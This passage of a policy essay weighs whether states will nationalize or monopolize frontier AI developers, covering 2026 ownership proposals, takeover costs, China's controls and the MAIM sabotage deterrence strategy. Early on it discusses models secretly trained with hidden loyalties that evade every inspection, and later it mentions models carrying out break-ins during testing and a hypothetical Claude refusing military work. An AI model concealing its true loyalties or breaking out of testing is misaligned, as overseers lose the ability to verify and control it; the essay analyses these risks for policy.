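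Cotra proposes two rules that would deal with disloyal companies without seizing them. A developer would have to sell any model it used internally, so it could not secretly build up a private advantage. It would also have to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to do something else. Outsiders would have to verify that the developer followed both rules.

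The first rule is nearly the opposite of a monopoly, because it would spread the best systems to anyone who could pay. It also conflicts with security, because a developer whose model was too dangerous to sell would have to either forgo using it internally or sell it anyway. The second rule depends on inspectors finding a hidden loyalty in a trained model, and a skilled developer might be able to hide one from every test they have.

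If inspectors can't tell whom a model obeys, the third premise becomes much stronger, because a government could not distinguish a loyal company from a disloyal one. But seizing the company would not solve the problem, since officials would then own a model that its former owners had trained and would depend on the same researchers to tell them whether it was safe to use.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

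In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a national programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first recommendation in the commission's annual report. Harris and Harris cite it as part of a growing demand for government involvement.

The Commission asked for less than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. It specifically proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the supplies they needed. It did not ask Congress to ban private frontier models, so Congress could have adopted the whole recommendation and left every developer in private hands. By December 2026, Congress had set up no such programme.

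Harris and Harris also recommend much less than a monopoly, although they provide the best available evidence for the third premise. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris suggest a partnership in which private companies do the technical work, perhaps under the Department of Energy. Officials would supervise at a high level and concentrate on security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

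A government that needs private investment also has a financial reason to keep the companies in business. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That total equals almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris therefore propose keeping private investors in the project by giving them a share of the profits from models that are safe to sell.

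### Calls for public ownership in 2026

Public ownership of AI became a mainstream political subject in the summer of 2026, but most of its supporters were not seeking a monopoly. President Trump, whose interest was mainly in money, proposed in early June that Americans should own equity in companies such as OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but no legal mechanism existed for this plan. A few days later, Trump said that if the companies gave something back, "the public will become very rich".

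Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading developer give the US government 5% of its equity. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026). CNBC described the offer as a way to reduce political pressure, while Techdirt called it a demand by Trump for a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Either way, a 5% stake would give the government very little say over what OpenAI built.

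Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have power over the largest AI companies as well as money from them. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on these companies, payable in stock. His office says a 5% annual dividend from the resulting fund would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he also proposed giving the government equal representation on each company's board.

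With half the votes, the commission could block almost any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, which could give it real control over a developer. But private shareholders would keep the other half, and the bill is meant to secure public accountability rather than exclusive possession. The bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

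The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders went further in one respect by proposing full public ownership of two developers. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed that if investors abandoned the companies, they should become something like national laboratories, with public utilities running their data centres. Their reasoning is almost the reverse of the monopoly argument. They think the best models are nearly interchangeable and may never make a profit, and they call the goal of replacing people with AGI fanciful. They would nationalize the companies because the companies might fail, rather than because they might become too powerful, and would let other private developers carry on.

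The journalist Spencer Ackerman came closest to the monopoly argument in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), called this a question of sovereignty and proposed using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensating their owners. But the Act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution requires compensation. Even a successful seizure would not create a monopoly unless Congress also stopped new companies from replacing the old ones.

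Opponents warn that small government stakes in AI developers could lead to much more state control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute treats full ownership and small shareholdings as versions of the same mistake, and points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. David Sacks, who helped shape Trump's AI policy, has warned fellow conservatives about "Central Government AI". They are right that officials could use a government stake to put pressure on a developer, for instance over its models' answers about the president. But the developer would still own its models, and its competitors would still be free to build better ones.

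## The argument that states will settle for less than a monopoly

Many people who expect governments to tighten control over AI don't expect them to seize it. In their view, a government wants a few specific powers: early warning of what a new model can do, priority access to the best models for its intelligence agencies and military, strong protection for the weights, and a way to stop a dangerous release. They argue that laws and contracts can provide all of these while the companies stay in private hands, so a government that had these powers would gain little by taking the companies over.

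### Enough control without ownership

The Cairo Review expects the United States to end up treating frontier developers much as it treats weapons makers. The companies would stay private, but they would have to report to officials, give the government priority in a crisis, and have many staff with security clearances. Officials would first make sure they could see what developers were doing, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and then draw the companies into classified work with secure sites and priority for chips and power. They would seriously consider seizing the companies only if all this failed or a crisis intervened.

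A state can have a lot of control over a defence company without owning it. Private shareholders own Lockheed Martin, but the company can't sell an F-35 fighter abroad without the US government's approval, and the Pentagon largely decides what the next version will do.

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 also supports the forecast. The Commerce Department owned no part of Anthropic, yet its letter made two leading models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) contrasts this with a technical failure or a business decision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning. Anthropic has a good reason to cooperate, as it has since told investors in its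 prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Governments can also improve security without owning anything. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest that the US government could protect several developers itself, or set very high security standards and make the companies pay to meet them. They think the companies might well accept the cost because so much money is at stake.

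These arrangements work only while companies comply and no single system is decisive. Lockheed gains nothing from an F-35 until a government buys it, but a developer could use a superintelligence itself. If it did, the government might be too late to stop it with a fine or a cancelled contract.

A government also needs the developer's continued cooperation, because a model loses its value quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, writing as a former technical employee of a frontier developer, estimates that a model the military obtained under pressure would fall behind the best closed models within three months.

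Officials may also want shares for reasons unrelated to control. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in June as companies in which the government might take direct stakes. The forecast is therefore too strong if it means governments will never want to own any part of a developer, though such stakes would not amount to a monopoly.

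### What a takeover would cost

*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, and that OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion. Buying both companies at those prices would cost $2.75 trillion, about two-fifths of what the US federal government spends in a year, and Google, Meta and SpaceX would still be free to compete.

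A government that bought the companies would also take on their commitments to pay for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. The government would get the use of many chips for this money. It would also get Anthropic's cash, which stood at $131 billion before its IPO.

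Even the market price would be hard to settle. Pejic reports that Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December. That added about a third to the company's value, or roughly half a trillion dollars, so the date of a seizure could greatly affect the cost to taxpayers.

A state may be able to gain control much more cheaply. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, first imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51% would cost $102 million and bring the same control. At Anthropic, voting power is almost entirely separate from economic ownership. The founders' company holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust holds another that lets it appoint most of the board. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's economic value.

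A government that took only those two shares would control Anthropic, and Porcaro thinks the compensation might be far below the market value. The government would probably have to pay something, because control has value. Other shareholders would sue, judges might be sceptical of such an untested approach, and the president would probably still need Congress's approval. But the idea seriously weakens the claim that a takeover is unaffordable.

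The price of buying a developer could also collapse. Schneier and Sanders point out that frontier models lose their value within months, which leaves developers little time to earn back what they spent on training. If investors abandoned a developer, the government could buy it cheaply, but officials would be less likely to fear its power.

Cheng and Katzke forecast soft nationalization, but their critics argue that these obstacles would matter little to a government that truly feared superintelligence. The response to Covid supports the critics. Within weeks in 2020, Congress appropriated a share of GDP that would be about $3 trillion today, enough to buy both Anthropic and OpenAI at the prices above.

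Cheng and Katzke replied that officials could get the control they wanted over military and security uses without ownership, so it was unclear what ownership would add. They also thought policymakers might take three to five years to become as concerned as AI researchers, and would try milder measures in the meantime. The first reply is better, because officials may not have long to try milder measures. At METR's current estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold in three years.

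### Staff who can leave

Money can't buy everything that makes a developer successful. jhallard notes that researchers in California can move freely between competitors, and that many of the most important ones are already rich enough to leave if they dislike what their employer is doing. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it did not return to the frontier.

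To show what coercion might do, jhallard imagines the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic escalating. The Pentagon obtains the newest Claude and finds that it refuses some military work because of how Anthropic trained it. After a legal fight, Anthropic has to produce a version that doesn't refuse. Staff do the work but stop staying late, become more formal with each other and take twice as long. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors start to worry about politics, and Anthropic struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, and ends up controlling a company no longer at the frontier.

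Anthropic's actual year went better. The Pentagon excluded it and the Commerce Department took its best models off the market, but it still shared first place on Epoch AI's index in November and raised $107 billion from its IPO and a private placement. So heavy pressure alone was not enough to start this decline. But officials never made Anthropic retrain Claude or appointed anyone to its board, so 2026 did not test the measures jhallard thinks would do the most damage.

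Congress might fund a takeover out of fear of superintelligence, but it can't make unwilling researchers do good work. The researchers would have to share that fear. Many physicists went willingly to Los Alamos during the Second World War because they were afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

The staff may also lose their bargaining power as AI takes over more of the research. In jhallard's example, a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, while one that depends on 15 executives overseeing automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have plenty of experience with. Officials might therefore do best to wait, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

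Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to competitors if it doesn't. The risk of losing staff is thus a good reason to expect governments to hold back now, but it may matter least when superintelligence is close and a government most wants to take over.

### Fewer developers, but perhaps not one

A state monopoly would be easier to impose if the market left only one American developer, because the government would have only one company to absorb. Frontier training favours large companies, since a developer has to pay for a training run however few customers it has. Hadshar and Davidson accept that rising costs will push developers out, but argue that this need not continue until only one is left.

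Their main reason is the ratio of revenue to cost. Suppose the whole market for frontier AI brings in 300 a year, each developer spends 100 on training, and developers share the revenue equally. One developer would make a profit of 200. Two would get 150 each and make a profit of 50 each, and three would get 100 each and break even. A fourth would reduce each developer's revenue to 75, so all four would lose money. The table shows how each developer's profit changes if training costs rise and revenue does not.

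| Training cost per developer | One developer | Two developers | Three developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50 | 0 | −25 |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | −50 | −75 |
| 200 | 100 | −50 | −100 | −125 |
| 350 | −50 | −200 | −250 | −275 |

If training costs 150, the market can support two developers, and at 200 only one. At 350 even a single developer would need a subsidy, perhaps from the state. In general, the market can support a second developer as long as total revenue is at least double the cost of training.

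The number of developers the market can support therefore depends on whether revenue keeps up with cost. If costs tripled every year and revenue only doubled, the market in the example would have room for two developers after one year and only one after two. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. But Pejic reports that revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI has been growing by roughly 50% a quarter, which would multiply it by about five in a year. While that lasts, revenue is growing faster than cost, which makes room for more developers.

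Current figures also suggest that the market could support more than one developer. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, or about $4.9 billion a quarter. In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion, more than five times that quarterly figure. This ratio overstates how many developers the market can support, because running models for customers is also expensive. Both companies made an operating loss that quarter, and OpenAI's was 24 times as large as Anthropic's.

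Equal shares are unrealistic too, since a stronger company can cut its prices or outspend the others. Pejic expects two companies, Anthropic and Google, to end up sharing the market, partly because OpenAI will struggle to raise money on good terms. Parekh also expects two, but thinks they will be Anthropic and OpenAI.

Hadshar and Davidson add that competition may produce enough innovation to offset the cost of duplicated training, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies. These are reasons to doubt that the market will leave only one developer, but they would not stop a determined government. Congress could merge profitable companies and exempt the merged company from antitrust law.

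An intelligence explosion could also put one developer far ahead, even if the market could support several. Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to limit this risk, including outside oversight and cheap access for customers to models close to the leader's best. They also suggest making the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, a measure that allows for improvements in method. Competitors would then never be more than a factor of ten behind on that measure, even if the leader gained a factor of ten in a few weeks. But the government would have to impose the rule before the leader became powerful enough to refuse, and selling weights to more companies would give spies more places to steal them.

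### Models that a national monopoly can't cover

A government can enforce a monopoly only where its laws or soldiers reach. Suppose Congress banned private frontier models in January. If open-weight models stayed four to ten months behind, depending on the test, anyone could download a model as good as the banned ones sometime between May and November, probably from a Chinese developer.

Tighter American control could also help foreign developers. The Cairo Review argues that when Washington can delay or withdraw a model without explanation, businesses and governments abroad have more reason to choose open-weight Chinese models, which nobody can switch off. A full monopoly would push nearly all of the American developers' foreign customers toward those models at once.

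Expensive training may not protect a monopoly for long either. Grogan recalls Amodei's 2024 prediction that frontier training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, at a reported training cost of less than $6 million. Open-weight models were still months behind the frontier at the end of 2026, so Grogan is wrong to conclude that they have reached it. But the example shows that a follower may need to spend far less than the leader.

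A government might still want a monopoly on the best systems, because even a lead of a few months could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion. A ban might also lengthen that lead, because foreign developers could no longer train their models on the answers of the best American ones.

A state could monopolize the most capable systems alongside a large private industry with slightly weaker models. The government would probably need that industry, because banks, hospitals and software makers would have to defend themselves against attackers using any models they could download. Leakage is therefore a good reason to doubt that a state would control all advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would keep the most capable systems for itself.

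### Thierer's forecast and his preference

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a broad case against government control of AI in June 2026. He argues that industries discover which ideas work through competition. If the government owned or directed AI, officials would have to choose which companies and methods to support, and companies would put more effort into pleasing officials than into improving their products. Thierer expects the United States would lose ground to other countries as a result, and thinks officials would use their influence to control what models output.

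His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and prices. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Jimmy Carter appointed to run the board in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only effective remedy was to abolish it.

Thierer's forecast is about what would happen if the government took control. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman similarly predict that Senator Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies would destroy American leadership in AI. He also wants Americans to reject every form of state ownership, including small stakes, and rely on broad taxes and general regulation instead. Someone could accept the forecast and still want state control, for instance because they thought safety was worth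 slower progress.

The forecast is plausible, but his examples don't establish it for every kind of control. The Civil Aeronautics Board restricted competition between private airlines, which is different from holding a small stake in a developer. Bell Labs belonged to a heavily regulated telephone monopoly when its scientists invented the transistor.

We can't tell from any of this whether governments will hold back, and Thierer's own examples show that they often haven't. The federal government controlled airlines' routes and fares for about forty years. His argument would make a monopoly less likely mainly by persuading officials that a monopoly would help China, and it would be much less persuasive if China overtook the United States while American developers were still private.

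### When each forecast would win

| Condition | A monopoly becomes more likely if | Lesser controls are more likely to last if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | AI improves too fast for licences and contracts to keep up, and officials notice | Progress is slow enough for officials to adjust the rules |
| Size of the lead | One developer gets so far ahead that no competitor can replace or check it | Several developers stay close together |
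| Major incident | A private developer's system does great harm despite strict rules | Attackers use a foreign or downloaded model, which a domestic monopoly would not have stopped |
| Company defiance | The only company with a crucial system refuses to cooperate | One of several suppliers refuses, and the government buys elsewhere |
| War | Leaders think a superintelligence could decide the outcome | The armed forces mainly need large amounts of existing AI quickly |

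In 2026 most of these conditions favoured controls short of a monopoly. No leading developer was far ahead of the others, the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, and the break-ins that models carried out during testing did little lasting damage.

A government at war might buy most of its AI from private companies and take over only the project it thought could win the war. The United States did something similar in the Second World War, when Boeing built bombers as a private contractor while the Army owned the plants that made material for the atomic bomb.

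An intelligence explosion would change several of the conditions at once. It would speed up progress, could put one developer far ahead, and would make that developer less dependent on staff who might resign. It would also leave Congress very little time to pass the law that an American monopoly requires.

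## China, states without frontier developers, and the reaction of rivals

An American president would need a new law to create a state monopoly on frontier AI. No court or legislature is likely to stop China's leaders from taking over a developer, yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are still privately owned. The Cairo Review explains that Beijing steers its companies so closely that it has little need to seize them.

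### How China directs its developers

Since 2023, companies have had to register most public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment, which covers political content as well as safety. This lets officials decide whether those chatbots can be released in the country. Like the American order of June 2026, the rule does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

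In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but officials would oversee companies that license the technology abroad or install it on foreign servers. The American directive of June did nearly the opposite by restricting foreigners' use of an online service.

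Within days of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered to publish models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue "their commercialization efforts as usual". Officials had considered going further. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because they were worried about American models such as Mythos.

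Beijing also restricts the people who build the models. Leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since early 2026, according to Bloomberg sources cited by the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA in *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Officials widened the limits in September, and the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for a short trip. Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the start-up Manus.

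State money gives officials a less visible kind of influence. The Cairo Review reports that the agency in charge of China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in computing power. The current five-year plan provides for state purchases of computing services, evaluation of models, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. American export controls strengthen this influence, because a developer that can't buy enough advanced chips abroad has to stay on good terms with whoever allocates them at home.

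The Communist Party has its own presence inside the companies. Its rules call for a party cell wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate the cell's activities. In 2021 a state-backed fund also took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats.

Reporters have documented the travel limits, the Manus deal and the October registrations, but much less is public about what party officials ask developers to do, or whether anyone has withheld chips from a company that displeased officials.

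### When Beijing might go further

The claim that strong powers make seizure unnecessary is only half convincing, because the same powers would also make seizure easy. An American president would have to pay trillions of dollars in compensation and defeat a legal challenge, while Chinese leaders who wanted a developer could probably take it over within days.

Beijing's better reason not to take over AI developers is the damage a takeover would do. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but can't compel good research. Chinese developers depend on young engineers, commercial customers and the exchange of ideas with foreigners, so a company that answered mainly to officials could fall behind even if the state gave it plenty of chips. The travel limits already carry some of this risk. Bloomberg suggests that they may lead ambitious specialists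 to emigrate early in their careers, before the state considers them important.

The Cairo Review lists five situations in which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- A developer becomes indispensable and resists official guidance.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to chips.
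- The United States or an ally crosses a dangerous threshold in AI while China still relies on private companies with other priorities.
- Developers move their computing beyond Beijing's reach, for instance to data centres abroad.

Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licences, compulsory access for officials and direct instructions. A takeover would follow only if these failed.

An American breakthrough is the most important of the five for superintelligence, because it could lead the Chinese government to seize DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. Chinese leaders might also act on a mistaken report of a breakthrough.

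### States that make no frontier models

Almost every other government is in a weaker position, because nobody in its territory makes frontier AI that it could monopolize. Woodward and Rogoyski call these countries dependent states. They learned from their allies' experience in June 2026 that access to American models could end within days, without published criteria or a contractual remedy, and that an alliance gave no protection. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

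Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, although allied with Washington, built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Copying frontier AI would be harder still, because a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation satellite works for a decade or more. A country would have to keep spending to keep up.

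The least demanding remedy is a promise of access. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and compensation when access ends. Such promises can require concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI campus. Promises of access are also least reliable when they matter most, because a government that believed a superintelligence could decide a war might break almost any promise to keep sharing it.

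Domestic data centres offer firmer but narrower protection. A government can run models for its ministries and power grid on its own machines for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the chips and buildings for one frontier-scale cluster cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Britain has chosen the cheaper option. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Even domestic data centres usually run on chips from American companies.

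The obvious choice of model for a domestic data centre is an open-weight one. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a hosting service can cut off access as easily as the original developer can. Governments also need enough hardware to run the model, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3.

Both Washington and Beijing could restrict the supply of new open-weight models. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, and in August Woodward and Rogoyski warned that Beijing could also withhold future ones. Beijing's October proposals made that warning more plausible. Nobody can remotely delete a copy that a government has already stored, but it will fall steadily further behind what attackers use.

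Some governments hope for international rules. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

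The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact, because it includes both the United States and China. But the announced topics cover how countries build and use AI, and none plainly covers continued access, which Britain lost in June. A compact would also need inspectors, or at least consequences for violations, to restrain a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage.

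A few dependent states have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could slow an American or Chinese project by stopping supplies. A cutoff would take effect slowly, because the country could go on using the chips it already had. Taiwan in particular could hardly risk a quarrel with Washington.

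### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival with its own frontier developers and nuclear weapons has stronger options. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate through AI, others would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It would work in four steps:

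1. **Detection.** Spies, hackers and satellites watch a rival's data centres, chips and researchers for signs of a bid for superintelligence.
2. **Threat.** The watching state says which projects it would consider intolerable. The leading example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct research on better AI without human help.
3. **Sabotage.** If the rival goes ahead, the watching state begins with covert damage to training runs. It can then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.
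4. **Restraint.** The rival expects its project to fail, so it stops or never starts. Both sides then have a reason to accept inspections.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, which deters a nuclear power from attacking because the other side could retaliate. MAIM instead relies on attacking before the dangerous weapon exists.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask whether this is a prediction or advice. It is both, but the prediction matters more here. If the prediction is right, a state that openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence would have to defend the project against foreign sabotage from the start.

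### Whether rivals could see the project and agree on a limit

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but these are imperfect signs of progress. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that better algorithms, architectures and uses of data matter as much and are harder to see. DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. An intelligence service could also overestimate a rival's progress. It could treat a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service as a bid for superintelligence, and might then sabotage a harmless project.

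The limit is also unclear because developers hand research over to AI a little at a time, whereas a missile launch is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney compare this gradual handover to slicing a salami, because no single step seems worth a war. METR estimates that AI assistance already drives most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though humans still direct the work. A Chinese official who had promised to act against fully automated research would struggle to say how close Anthropic was to it.

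MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that fully automated research may be too late a trigger, because it might lead to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could check this limit more easily, but governments would have to give up many ordinary uses of AI to comply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a limit based on a model's capabilities, such as advanced hacking ability, though a foreign government would struggle to test an unreleased model.

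Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have hinted that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react. The infrastructure example is weaker than it looks, because a country knows when its power grid has gone down but may never learn that a foreign data centre has started automating research.

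### Whether sabotage would work

Frontier AI projects are currently easy to damage but much harder to end. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres are huge, hot and hard to bury, and that rivals could disrupt the supply of chips for months or years. But Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

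Cyberattacks have limits too. MIRI points out that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, sabotage between the United States and China repeatedly slowed both countries' AI projects without halting either.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, failing at −10, and staying out at 0. If its project survives sabotage with probability *p*, and succeeds whenever it survives, the expected value of racing is 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 10. This is positive if *p* is above about 9%, so staying out is the better choice only if sabotage would work more than about 91% of the time.

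If the rival also threatened wider attacks that raised the loss from failure to 100, the project would be worth starting only with at least a 50% chance of survival. The threat would deter more, but carrying it out could start a war. If staying out meant letting the rival win, racing would look better in both cases.

Delay can still prevent a monopoly. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and an attack stops its work for six months. If its rival keeps going, the developer ends up two months behind. Its country would then have the same reason to attack the new leader, which is roughly what happened in the tabletop exercises. Sabotage may therefore be better at stopping one state from getting far ahead than at stopping superintelligence.

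### The risk of escalation

A strike on another nuclear power's data centres could easily lead to a wider war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear exchange. If so, the threat of sabotage isn't credible, and an American government that knew this could ignore it.

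*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives two other reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless activity. But in the 1962 missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think states would be more likely to accept such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

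The most dangerous time may be when each side suspects the other but neither is sure. An earlier critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how a government could fear that its rival is about to attack its AI project, decide that waiting would be worse, and attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They are largely right, since intelligence services would spy on foreign AI projects anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also accept that a race without deterrence risks escalation, but they expect any deterrence to be temporary because better chips and methods will make AI projects easier to conceal.

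Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and make attacks harder by protecting, dispersing and even hiding their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over racing or limiting progress. It draws on the Cold War, when protected nuclear forces gave each side less reason to fire first.

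This comparison works less well for AI because a protected AI project, unlike a missile that does nothing until someone launches it, can keep improving until it produces the advantage its rival fears. Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single step gives one country control over the other. If progress speeds up as much as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a well-protected project would look like a very serious threat.

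### How one side's caution can look like preparation for war

Each government can misread the other's controls even if neither is planning an attack. The Cairo Review says Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington would not let a private company's values limit its military use of AI. American analysts often assume that China's developers are already effectively nationalized, although the Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry.

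Before the present dispute, Chinese military writers already treated a private company's success as an extension of American state power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on their writing about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go.

| Measure | Likely reason at home | What a rival could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| American officials see new models before release | To find dangerous abilities early | The military gets a head start with each model |
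| China limits its researchers' travel | To stop staff and ideas from leaving | China is gathering experts for a secret project |
| Either government helps guard model weights | To stop theft | The developer now works for the state |
| Either government buries or disperses data centres | To survive an attack | It plans to race and wants to be safe from sabotage |

Some of these conclusions would be partly correct, which makes the others easier to believe. A government that reacts by tightening its own controls then gives its rival more evidence. Beijing's discussions after Mythos about limiting access to its models may be an early example.

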